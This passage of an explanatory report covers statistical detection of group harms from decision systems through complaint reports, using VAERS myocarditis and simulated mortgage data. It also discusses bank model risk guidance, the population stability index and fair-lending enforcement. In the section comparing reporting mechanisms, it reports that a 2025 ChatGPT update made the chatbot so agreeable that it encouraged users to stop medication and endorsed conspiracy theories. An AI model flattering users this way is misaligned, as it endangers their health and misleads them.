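A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. By Bayes' rule, μ / μ⁰ equals the group's reports per member divided by the reports per person in the whole population. Reports per person are harms per person multiplied by reports per harm, so:

μ / μ⁰ = relative risk × (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

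Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone. Reports alone don't reveal the last factor, so the analyst has to assume an upper limit for it, b. If the left side is at least β and the last factor is at most b, then:

relative risk ≥ β / b

In Dai and colleagues' example, no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, and the test finds a group over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75. That group's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average. These invented figures for the lender fit the example:

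| | Group | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,400 (14%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Reports | 175 | 1,000 |
| Reports per wrongful refusal | 0.125 | 0.1 |

The group makes up 10% of applicants and files 17.5% of the reports. Its relative risk is 1.4, but an analyst who assumed that everyone complains equally readily would estimate it at 1.75.

### A bet on every report

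Reports arrive one at a time, and the analyst wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking repeatedly with an ordinary test would produce too many false alarms, a problem that also arises in drug surveillance. Dai and colleagues' preferred version avoids this by measuring evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against H₀.

The gambler starts with $1 for each group. Before each report arrives, the gambler picks a stake, λ, between 0 and 1. The report then multiplies the gambler's money by one of two numbers:

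- 1 + λ × (1 − βμ⁰) if the person belongs to the group
- 1 − λ × βμ⁰ if the person doesn't

The test itself keeps the logarithm of the money, so each report adds the logarithm of one of these numbers to a running total.

If a group makes up 10% of the population, β is 2 and the stake is 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the group files 40% of reports, the average multiplier is 1.1 and the money grows.

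If the analyst accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm, the test flags the group once the gambler has turned $1 into $10. Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, a gambler who can't expect to gain has at most a 10% chance of ever doing this, however long the game lasts. The analyst can therefore check after each report without deciding in advance when to stop. The drug safety test described earlier also allows continuous checking, but its threshold depends on how long the surveillance will last.

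The guarantee requires the gambler to set each stake before seeing the next report. The test starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after every report so that the winnings stay close to what the best constant stake would have earned.

Testing many groups makes a false alarm more likely, so Dai and colleagues divide the 10% risk equally among them (a Bonferroni correction). With 29 groups, the gambler must reach $290 on any one group to raise an alarm. In the example with 40% of reports, a constant stake of 0.5 would reach $10 after about 32 reports and $290 after about 79. Testing ten times as many groups would add only about 32 more reports, because the money grows exponentially.

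The researchers compared this test with two simpler ones, one cautious and one quick. Both count a group's reports and flag the group when the count passes a rising limit. The cautious test keeps its guaranteed false alarm rate with any number of reports. The quick test does so only approximately, and only after many reports, so the researchers made it wait for a minimum number.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

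The vaccine data came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US database that accepts reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers. Dai and colleagues took the reports that mentioned myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and ran the betting test on the reports in the order they arrived in 2021.

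| β | Men aged 18 to 29 flagged | Boys aged 12 to 17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | after 61 reports (23 March) | after 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | after 69 reports (28 March) | after 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | after 80 reports (5 April) | after 302 reports (15 May) |

Younger boys could not have appeared much sooner, because regulators did not authorize a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. With β at 2, the quick test flagged young men after 34 reports and the cautious one after 69. The order of the reports also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting test flagged a group by the hundredth report in about 80 of the runs.

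The test's finding was correct and early. One of the studies that confirmed young men as the most affected group appeared in 2022 and used VAERS reports up to August 2021. But the researchers who ran the test knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that early case studies could have prompted the search, although the three they cite appeared after 23 March.

A flag in this experiment also means less than it seems to. To choose β, Dai and colleagues used a second formula, which gives the share of a group that suffered the harm:

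rate of harm ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

Here f is how often unharmed members of the group report, and t is how often harmed members do, both as multiples of the whole population's average reporting rate. If β = 1.5, f = 1 and t = 2, then at least half the group was harmed. For the vaccines, the researchers assumed that f was at most 2 in any group and set β to 2, which makes the lower limit on the share harmed zero. On that assumption, a flag shows only that at least some young men had myocarditis after vaccination.

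Myocarditis is more common in young men than in most people even without a vaccine, so this pattern doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness. Separating the vaccine's effect from that existing difference requires the usual rate for each group. The researchers considered using these rates but pointed out that the rates are tiny and that comparing them with reports requires knowing how many cases go unreported.

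### Simulated complaints about mortgages

Mortgages allowed a stricter check because the correct answer was already known. US lenders must disclose data on their mortgage applications. In 2021, Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner, journalists at The Markup, used the 2019 data to show large racial disparities in approvals among applicants with similar finances. The data contain decisions but no complaints, so Dai and colleagues simulated them.

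The researchers used data on about 183,000 applicants for conventional loans at three of the largest lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning their debts were low compared with their income. They tried three patterns of reporting among refused applicants. In the first, 90% of those with healthy ratios reported, and the share fell in steps to 10% of those with the worst ratios. In the second, everyone reported. In the third, which they considered unlikely, 10% of those with healthy ratios reported and 90% of those with the worst ratios did.

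The table gives the number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, averaged over 100 random orderings. That group's true relative risk is in brackets.

| β | Healthy ratios report most | Everyone reports | Healthy ratios report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
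| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

On average, the flagged groups really were refused more often despite healthy ratios, even when most reports came from people who had not suffered this harm. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. In the first pattern, one of the 100 runs at β = 1.8 still had not flagged anyone after 40,000 reports. The cautious test failed in all 100 of those runs, and in 24 of 100 runs when everyone reported.

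The number of reports needed rises steeply with β because the test has to distinguish the group's share of reports from β × μ⁰, and the gap between them shrinks as β grows. Suppose a group makes up 2% of applicants and files 4% of reports. With β at 1.2, the test compares 4% with 2.4%, which takes about 1,500 reports even with the best possible stakes. With β at 1.8, it compares 4% with 3.6%, which takes about 32,000. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low β and rerunning the test with higher values, which doesn't invalidate the result. Small groups also take longer to detect than large ones with the same relative risk.

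Testing quickly also meant flagging groups whose risk was barely above normal. With β at 1.6 and healthy applicants reporting least, the quick test needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05.

The results were far better than the β / b formula could have guaranteed. When everyone reported, one group's reports per harm were 2.3 times the average, because many of its refused applicants had poor ratios. With β at 1.2, the formula then guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 1.2 / 2.3 = 0.52, which doesn't rule out below-average harm. The true figure was 1.65, which the researchers knew because they had the lenders' data. Someone with only the reports would have needed a β of 2.76 to be sure of a relative risk of at least 1.2.

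The measure of harm is also open to question. Suppose two groups of equal size apply for mortgages, 60% of one and 40% of the other have healthy ratios, and the lender refuses a tenth of the applicants with healthy ratios in each group. The harm then affects 6% of the first group, 4% of the second and 5% of all applicants. The first group's relative risk is 6% divided by 5%, or 1.2, the level at which the researchers wanted an alarm, although the lender refused applicants with healthy ratios at the same rate in both groups. A healthy ratio also doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, since the public data leave out credit scores.

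### Who complains, and who can't

Mortgage lending is unusual because the makeup of the affected population is public. For hiring software or a housing subsidy, only the deployer or vendor may know who applied, and many applicants don't state their race. Errors in a group's estimated share of applicants directly distort the result. If a group makes up 14% of applicants and the analyst believes it is 10%, the group will seem over-represented in complaints by a factor of 1.4 when nothing is wrong. For the vaccines, Dai and colleagues had separate figures for age and sex and multiplied them, which assumes that men made up the same share of vaccinated people at every age.

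The simulated reporting rates were far higher than any likely in practice. If 1% of refused applicants complained, spread evenly across groups, the 519 reports in the table would require about 52,000 refusals, and the 9,977 reports would require almost a million. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 30,400 mortgage complaints across all lenders in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), and the most common subject was trouble with payments.

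When few harmed people complain, complaint rates can also differ between groups by a larger factor. The rates can't differ at all if every harmed person complains, but if only 1% complain on average, a group's apparent risk doubles when 2% of its harmed members complain.

Differences between US states suggest how large such gaps might be. In 2025 the CFPB received about 41 complaints per 1,000 residents from Mississippi, 2 from Vermont and 20 nationally. With b at 1.25, the formula would imply that people in Mississippi had financial problems worth complaining about at least 1.6 times as often as average. That may be true, but credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute entries on their credit reports, may also be more active there, and the complaints alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

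The formula allows for groups that complain more readily than average, but it can miss harm to groups that complain less. If a group's members report half as readily as average, its relative risk must exceed 2.4 before its over-representation passes 1.2. The people least likely to complain are often those who can't tell that anything went wrong. Patients left out of the extra care programme because of the cost score had no decision letter to complain about. Refused mortgage applicants do get a letter, but many told the CFPB that the lender hadn't clearly explained the reason. Robodebt recipients knew their own earnings, so they were better able to tell that something was wrong.

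The test also misses a harm that falls equally on everyone. If the housing office's wrongful refusals rose from 2% to 3% in every group, complaints would increase but each group's share of them would stay the same. The test can also use groups that aren't demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest testing batches of a medicine to find a faulty one, and an analyst could group housing applicants by branch or by the version of the software that assessed them. Someone would have to think of the right grouping beforehand, just as someone had to choose myocarditis.

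### From single complaints to a pattern

In a wider proposal, revised in June 2026, Dai and colleagues describe "aggregated individual reporting", in which people report their experiences with one system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain findings lead to action. The researchers know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. VAERS does all of this for vaccines, but the other three collections in the table each lack some part.

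| | What one report describes | How the reports come together | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAERS | A reaction to a named vaccine | Analysts compare counts with usual rates | Further investigation |
| CFPB complaint database | A problem with a named company | Mostly one complaint at a time | A reply from the company |
| AI incident databases | A news event involving any AI system | Counts by type and severity | No set response |
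| Posts about ChatGPT, April 2025 | A user's own conversation | Likes and reposts | OpenAI withdrew an update |

Incident databases are the least useful for finding slow aggregate harm. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software. It describes how the police used the software, and a thousand such entries would not show how often the software misidentifies people. Nobody can calculate over-representation from these databases either, because their entries do not share a common affected population.

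The ChatGPT problem was the fastest of the four to be detected, at about a week. The update made the chatbot so agreeable that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Dai and colleagues think that likes and reposts on Twitter crudely combined reports by showing that many people had met the same problem. They contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversations. Those accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparable response. The researchers suggest that one reason is that Reddit presented them as individual stories, though they accept that the problem was also harder to fix.

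Almost everything about the April update made the problem easier to detect, and none of these advantages apply to a refused loan. The bad behaviour was obvious, often funny and easy to share, and it began on a known date. One company could also restore the previous version.

The proposal also compares possible administrators. A vendor can fix its own system but may prefer to keep findings quiet. A deployer can change how it uses the product. In one hospital system, clinicians report errors in software that writes up their appointments, and the hospital can pass the findings to the vendor. Outsiders have the least access and often run out of money, but they can still succeed. FairFare, a tool that pools ride-hailing drivers' pay records, contributed to new legislation.

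### Did consumer complaints lead to enforcement?

Dai and colleagues use the CFPB database as their example of reports that lead to no broader action. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company, which has to respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that insights from the database have led to.

The claim about enforcement is wrong. The CFPB's page *The Bureau’s Enforcement Work* lists consumer complaints among the sources that can lead it to open an investigation. WRAL's *Consumer Bureau Looks to End Public View of Complaints Database* reports that a wave of complaints about Wells Fargo helped prompt the investigation into accounts the bank had opened without customers' permission. There was other evidence against the bank too, as the Los Angeles Times had reported on its sales practices in 2013 and the city of Los Angeles had sued in 2015. Complaints also led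 to action against student loan servicers, debt collectors, mortgage lenders and credit card companies. Neither the CFPB page nor the WRAL article describes a formal statistical test, so the researchers' narrower point that the database mainly serves to resolve individual complaints still holds.

Using the database for such a test has become harder. Complaints rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, and 88% concerned credit reporting. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau blames credit repair firms and social media influencers. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud, but one credit reporting agency returned more than 90% of them, so the count may reflect that agency's policy as much as consumers' behaviour. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), people also use ChatGPT to write complaints,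 while credit agencies' software rejects batches that share phrases. Similar wording could therefore come from an organized campaign or from separate people using the same writing tool.

The betting test assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same population, and mass filing breaks that assumption. A single firm that files 1,000 complaints for clients in one city could cause the test to flag that city's residents. Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) describes changes announced in June 2026 that should make mass filing easier to spot, including two-factor login, disclosure of third parties and planned address checks. The test would also require data on which group each person belongs to, and only 10% of complaints in 2025 gave even the person's age.

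In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' written accounts, arguing that they were unverified and of little use. It called them a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences" (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*). Scott Pluta replied in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026) that companies could publish their side and that no account appeared until the company had confirmed the person was a customer. He also argued that online shops rely on unrepresentative reviews. That is a fair defence of publishing complaints as a warning to other customers, but neither his argument nor removing the text helps an analyst estimate relative risk.

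The written accounts mattered especially for decision systems because the database sorts complaints by company and product, not by software. If five lenders used the same faulty model, complaints from the applicants they refused would appear under five company names. An outside researcher could previously search the accounts for mentions of automated refusals or a particular vendor, at least where applicants knew enough to include them.

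## How banks manage the risk of credit models

A complaint rarely identifies the software behind a decision, but the lender usually can, because large US banks list their models and name someone responsible for each. Two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), described the practice in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 they replaced it with a shorter and looser text. Model risk management comes close to giving every decision system an owner. But supervisors designed it to protect banks, and a credit model can harm many borrowers at little cost to the bank.

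### A credit score after launch

Suppose a bank introduces a model that scores applicants for car loans. It predicts whether a borrower will default, meaning fall at least 90 days behind on payments, within two years. Loan officers see one score at a time, and a refusal gives them no reason for surprise. The bank's overall view of the model starts with an entry in its inventory, such as this invented one:

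| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict default within 24 months on new car loans |
| Owner | Head of car lending |
| Inputs | Application form, credit bureau file, income estimate from another of the bank's models |
| Uses | Approval, interest rate, forecasts of losses |
| Restrictions | No loans above $60,000, no commercial vehicles |
| Risk tier | High |
| Validation | Completed March 2026, next due March 2027 |
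| Known problems | Too few applicants under 21 to test |

A model's risk tier determines how much checking it gets. Banks usually base the tier on how much money depends on the model and what they use it for. A high-tier model might get a full validation before launch and a review every year, while a model that forecasts calls to a help desk might get a short check every few years.

The head of car lending is accountable for how the model is used and how well it performs, but also earns a bonus from lending. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted people with no stake in the result to validate the model, and separate control staff with the authority to restrict its use. This divides an owner's powers between the business that uses the model and the staff who check it.

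Before launch, the validators examine the model's data and reasoning and test it with extreme inputs. After launch, they compare its predictions with actual defaults, which bankers call back-testing. If 5,000 borrowers each had a predicted risk of 4%, the bank should expect about 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 14. A total of 236 would be 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number, enough to justify an investigation.

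The validators also run the same applicants through another model, such as a credit bureau's score. If both models predicted too few defaults, a weaker economy is a likely explanation. If only the bank's model did, the fault is more likely to be in that model. The two models may share the same data, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Validators also review cases where loan officers overruled the model. If officers approve applicants whom the model would have rejected, and those borrowers repay more often than predicted, the officers are using information that the model lacks.

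When validators find a fault, the bank can rebuild the model or limit its use, for instance by sending every applicant under 21 to a loan officer. Senior managers report the most important problems to the board, which decides whether the total risk is acceptable.

### Effective challenge and aggregate risk

The central idea in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose pay depends on launching models on time lacks the incentive to challenge them, and one who can't follow the mathematics lacks the competence. In Robodebt, staff such as Colleen Taylor understood the faults and reported them, but had no influence over the method.

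The supervisors did not expect a model's users to challenge it. They warned that users rarely question results that favour them, and may think a model is safe because business is going well. A lending manager will probably object to a model that rejects too many profitable customers, but has less reason to object if it rejects people whose business matters little to the bank.

Banks also have to consider aggregate model risk, which arises when models depend on each other or share data and assumptions. Suppose the car-loan model, a credit card model and a model that sets credit limits all count unpaid medical bills as a sign of risk. If the credit bureau stops recording those bills, all three will underestimate risk at once. If each model had an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail together in about one year in 8,000. If their failures had a shared cause,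 they could fail together as often as one year in 20.

The inventory lists each model's inputs, including other models, so someone can use it to find such connections. But each inventory covers only one bank. Like the employers that used pymetrics, a bank that buys a vendor's score can't see whether other users of the score have refused the same applicants it has.

### The population stability index

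Defaults take a long time to appear, so banks also monitor the scores themselves. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the scores of current applicants with those of applicants when the developers built the model. An analyst divides the scores into bands and calculates:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the band's original share of applicants and a is its share now. Suppose each of five bands originally contained a fifth of the applicants.

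| Score band | Original share (e) | Current share (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.470 | 0.0564 |
| Second | 20% | 24% | 0.04 | 0.182 | 0.0073 |
| Middle | 20% | 18% | −0.02 | −0.105 | 0.0021 |
| Fourth | 20% | 14% | −0.06 | −0.357 | 0.0214 |
| Highest | 20% | 12% | −0.08 | −0.511 | 0.0409 |

The products add up to a PSI of 0.128. None of them can be negative, because a − e and ln(a / e) always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. By custom, banks treat the mix of applicants as stable if the PSI is below 0.1, investigate if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is higher.

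A high PSI doesn't show that the model is wrong. Suppose the default rates in the five bands, from lowest to highest, are still 10%, 6%, 4%, 2% and 1%, as the model predicts. The expected default rate among all applicants rises from 4.6% to 5.8% only because more of them are in the riskier bands. The PSI also doesn't show the direction of the change. If the current shares were reversed, with 32% of applicants in the highest band and 12% in the lowest, it would still be 0.128.

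The usual thresholds do not depend on sample size. If nothing has changed and the original sample was large, the PSI multiplied by the number of current applicants roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. With five bands, the PSI will exceed 9.49 divided by the number of applicants by chance only 5% of the time. For a branch with 50 applicants a month, that limit is 0.19, and the PSI will pass 0.1 by chance in roughly three months out of ten. For a national lender with 100,000 applicants, the limit is about 0.0001. A PSI of 0.05 would then be overwhelming evidence of a change, but the lender's dashboard would show the applicants as stable.

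More seriously, the PSI uses no information about defaults. Suppose each band still contains a fifth of the applicants, but default rates have risen by half, to 15%, 9%, 6%, 3% and 1.5%. The average rate is now 6.9%, but the PSI is zero. The veterans' risk score shows that this can happen in practice, since its average stayed steady while outcomes changed.

### Waiting for defaults

A prediction about the next two years takes two years to check. If the car-loan model became less accurate in January 2027, the bank couldn't finish checking that month's loans until January 2029. At 10,000 applications a month, the model would have scored about 240,000 more people by then.

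For this reason, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended "early warning" measures in addition to the full comparison. The bank could count borrowers who fall 30 days behind within six months. If 1% normally do so and the bank makes 5,000 loans a month, it should expect a count of 50, with a standard deviation of seven. An increase to 1.5% would bring the count to 75, and the bank would see this by the end of July 2027. But early missed payments often have different causes from later defaults. Fraud and failed bank transfers tend to show up right away, while a borrower who loses a job in the second year may have made every payment on time until then.

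A bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 6,000 of its 10,000 applicants and 4% of those borrowers default. If the bank had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.4%, if none of the other 4,000 defaulted, to 42.4%, if all of them did. Analysts use several methods, known as reject inference, to narrow that range.

A bank can't observe how the applicants it refused would have repaid its loans. The cheapest way to estimate this is to assume that they would have behaved like approved applicants with similar records. This fails if the approved applicants had advantages the records don't show, such as an explanation that persuaded a loan officer to overrule the model. The bank can also ask a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But those lenders also chose whom to approve and may have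 charged more, and if they all use similar scores, some applicants will have no loans anywhere.

A more reliable method is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. Suppose the bank earns $600 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,400 on a default. Its model predicts a 12% default rate for applicants just below the cut-off, but the validators suspect that the true rate is 6%. With the same error risks as in the housing office example, about 150 loans would be enough to distinguish between the two rates. If the model were right, 18 borrowers would default and 132 would repay, for a net loss of about $18,000. That is a small loss for a large bank, but the 18 borrowers might lose their cars and damage their credit records.

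If a bank never lends to applicants its model rejects, it retrains the model only on people it approved, so it may keep refusing a type of applicant who would have repaid.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, with a cover letter titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The table draws on both sets of guidance, including the new text in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and a comparison in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

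| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly concerned | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets above $30 billion |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Simple arithmetic and fixed rules | No express exclusion | Excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
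| Independent validators | Detailed advice on incentives and reporting lines | Rigour matters more than organizational structure |
| Early warnings and overrides | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Reports to the board | Regular | Not mentioned |
| Banks that don't follow it | Could face criticism from examiners | No criticism for that alone |

Generative AI produces new text or images, and agentic AI plans and carries out tasks in several steps. The guidance still covers conventional machine-learning models, including most credit scores. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

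The agencies said they wanted each bank to match its controls to its own risks, and cited their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Orrick reports that people had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. That complaint is reasonable, because a bank with two simple models gains little from the procedures of a bank with 2,000, and staff who revalidate harmless models on a fixed schedule have less time for important ones.

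The exclusion of fixed rules is harder to justify. Robodebt harmed people by dividing their yearly income by 26, which a bank could treat as simple arithmetic. A rule that automatically refuses everyone who has changed jobs in the past six months would probably be excluded too, although it could refuse more people than a complex model. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a paper by a consultancy that advises banks on these controls, warns that leaving a tool out of the definition doesn't remove its risk.

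An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Its main concern is chains of AI agents, in which one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input and no one is clearly accountable for the result. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, even though the agencies had called it guidance. On that view, banks can't count on the new disclaimer to stop examiners from asking how they monitor AI. According to CRA, many model risk specialists welcomed the chance to concentrate on important models but worried about the lack of guidance on newer AI.

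In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to fill part of this gap with a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, to be issued "in the near future". In July CRA still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies have issued it since. Examiners had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

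In November the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests judging a system by what could happen if it fails, rather than by how technically sophisticated it is. It says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This reasoning weakens the case for the April decision to exclude simple rules.

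According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may consider the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed, keep an inventory, and name an owner for each use, but the framework doesn't require any of this. It partly addresses the complaint that supervisors left nothing in place of SR 11-7, but only for banks the OCC supervises.

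### How well the practice works

Evidence that model risk management prevents harm is mostly indirect. CRA notes that supervisors abroad, including in Britain and Canada, used SR 11-7 as a template, which shows that they trusted the approach but not that it reduced errors. Supervisors keep examination findings confidential, so the public rarely learns of models that validators stopped before launch. Public failures can therefore show how the controls fail, but not how often they work.

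JPMorgan Chase had a specialist Model Review Group when a trading unit in its Chief Investment Office lost more than $6 billion in 2012. That January, the group had approved a new model for estimating how much the unit might lose in a day. The unit's reported risk fell by about half, which let its traders stay within their limit. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that staff had run the model by manually copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to divide by their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was.

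The reviewers had noticed the manual process and called it error-prone. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the unit would automate the process, and nobody followed up. The bank had competent reviewers and a formal approval process, but the reviewers did not use their influence after approval. The bank found the formula error in a later review and abandoned the model in May, about four months after approving it. It found the problem that quickly because its traders were losing the bank's own money, and an error that costs only borrowers may not attract the same attention.

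### Harm that costs the bank little

The Federal Reserve and OCC explained in 2011 that banks should validate models because the bank as a whole ultimately bears the risk. SR 26-2 makes this focus on the bank's finances explicit. CRA points out that breaches of fair-lending law can lead to financial losses, so a bank can't ignore them. But under this reasoning, harm to borrowers matters only as much as it is likely to cost the bank money.

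The car-loan example shows how far the bank's interests can differ from the borrowers'. The bank breaks even when its expected loss equals its expected earnings:

p × $5,400 = (1 − p) × $600

The solution is p = 10%, so the bank should refuse anyone with a higher risk of default. About nine in ten of the people refused just past that point would have repaid, but refusing them still serves the bank's interest because the loans would lose money on average.

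Now suppose the model predicts a 12% risk for a group whose true risk is 8%. The bank refuses them all, though the loans would have earned it an average of 0.92 × $600 − 0.08 × $5,400 = $120 each. If it refuses 1,000 such people, it loses $120,000 in profit, and 920 people who would have repaid don't get a loan. A bank with $30 billion in assets could easily classify that error as immaterial.

In 2018, Wells Fargo disclosed that software it used to help decide which struggling homeowners could get easier mortgage terms had miscalculated lawyers' fees, in errors that dated back to 2010. The bank wrongly refused or failed to offer those terms to about 870 customers, 545 of whom lost their homes. It initially set aside $8 million for compensation, in a quarter when it earned $5.2 billion. Supervisors expected Wells Fargo to follow SR 11-7 for most of the time the errors persisted, but it is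 unclear whether its model inventory included the software. Under the new definition of a model, a bank could argue that a fee calculation is simple arithmetic and leave it out.

### Fair-lending tests

Banks test separately for discrimination, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Analysts first look for inputs that reveal a protected characteristic, then check whether similar applicants from different groups get different results. To look for disparate impact, they compare approval rates, often using the four-fifths rule from employment law. For most loans other than mortgages, they have to estimate applicants' race.

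If one group has a much lower approval rate, the analysts look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that does the job nearly as well with a smaller gap. They might remove an input, retrain the model and compare the two versions, as in this invented example:

| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With average default rate at the applicant's college | 0.780 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
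| Without it | 0.776 | 59% | 49% | 0.83 |

Removing the college's default rate hardly changes how well the model ranks borrowers, so the lender would struggle to justify keeping the rate. In ordinary validation, a validator would probably still prefer the model that includes it, because that model is slightly more accurate.

Analysts can also check whether the model is calibrated for each group. This check covers only approved borrowers, so it can miss the people an error harmed most. Outsiders can do some of this work for mortgages with the public data used in the simulated complaints, but that data doesn't include credit scores.

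### The Earnest settlement

The college example resembles a real case. In July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Campbell's office alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at each applicant's college. Two people with the same income and repayment history could get different scores because former students of their colleges had repaid at different rates. According to the office, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms as a result, and Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact.

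The office also objected to a rule, in use until 2023, that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. A bank examiner applying SR 26-2 might not count that rule as part of a model. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement requires it to adopt written policies for its models, test them for unfair results and keep records of its algorithms. These are familiar bank controls, but here their purpose is to protect applicants, and Earnest must report to the attorney general.

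Earnest is not a bank, so SR 11-7 didn't apply to it directly. A refused applicant could not have worked out the effect of the college default rate from a single refusal letter. Earnest had the applications and decisions it needed to measure that effect, and the authority to change the model, but according to the attorney general it didn't check.

### Federal retreat from disparate impact in credit

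Massachusetts relied on state law, and federal agencies have since stopped pursuing such cases. The CFPB applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through Regulation B, under which a neutral lending policy could for decades be illegal because of its effects, known as disparate impact. In November 2025 the bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from the regulation, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It argued that the act forbids only intentional discrimination. It had adopted its changes by June 2026, when it withdrew its advice on the special programmes as "now outdated" (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August.

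The rule faces two lawsuits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed one of them in federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). That suit seeks to overturn the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under that act.

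A lender now faces less risk from federal agencies if its model for car loans, credit cards or student loans unintentionally disadvantages a group. A bank that ranks its models by financial risk could reasonably decide to do less fair-lending testing. It would still have to consider states such as Massachusetts, whose attorney general can demand test results that federal examiners may no longer request.

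## Who is responsible for an algorithm in a hospital

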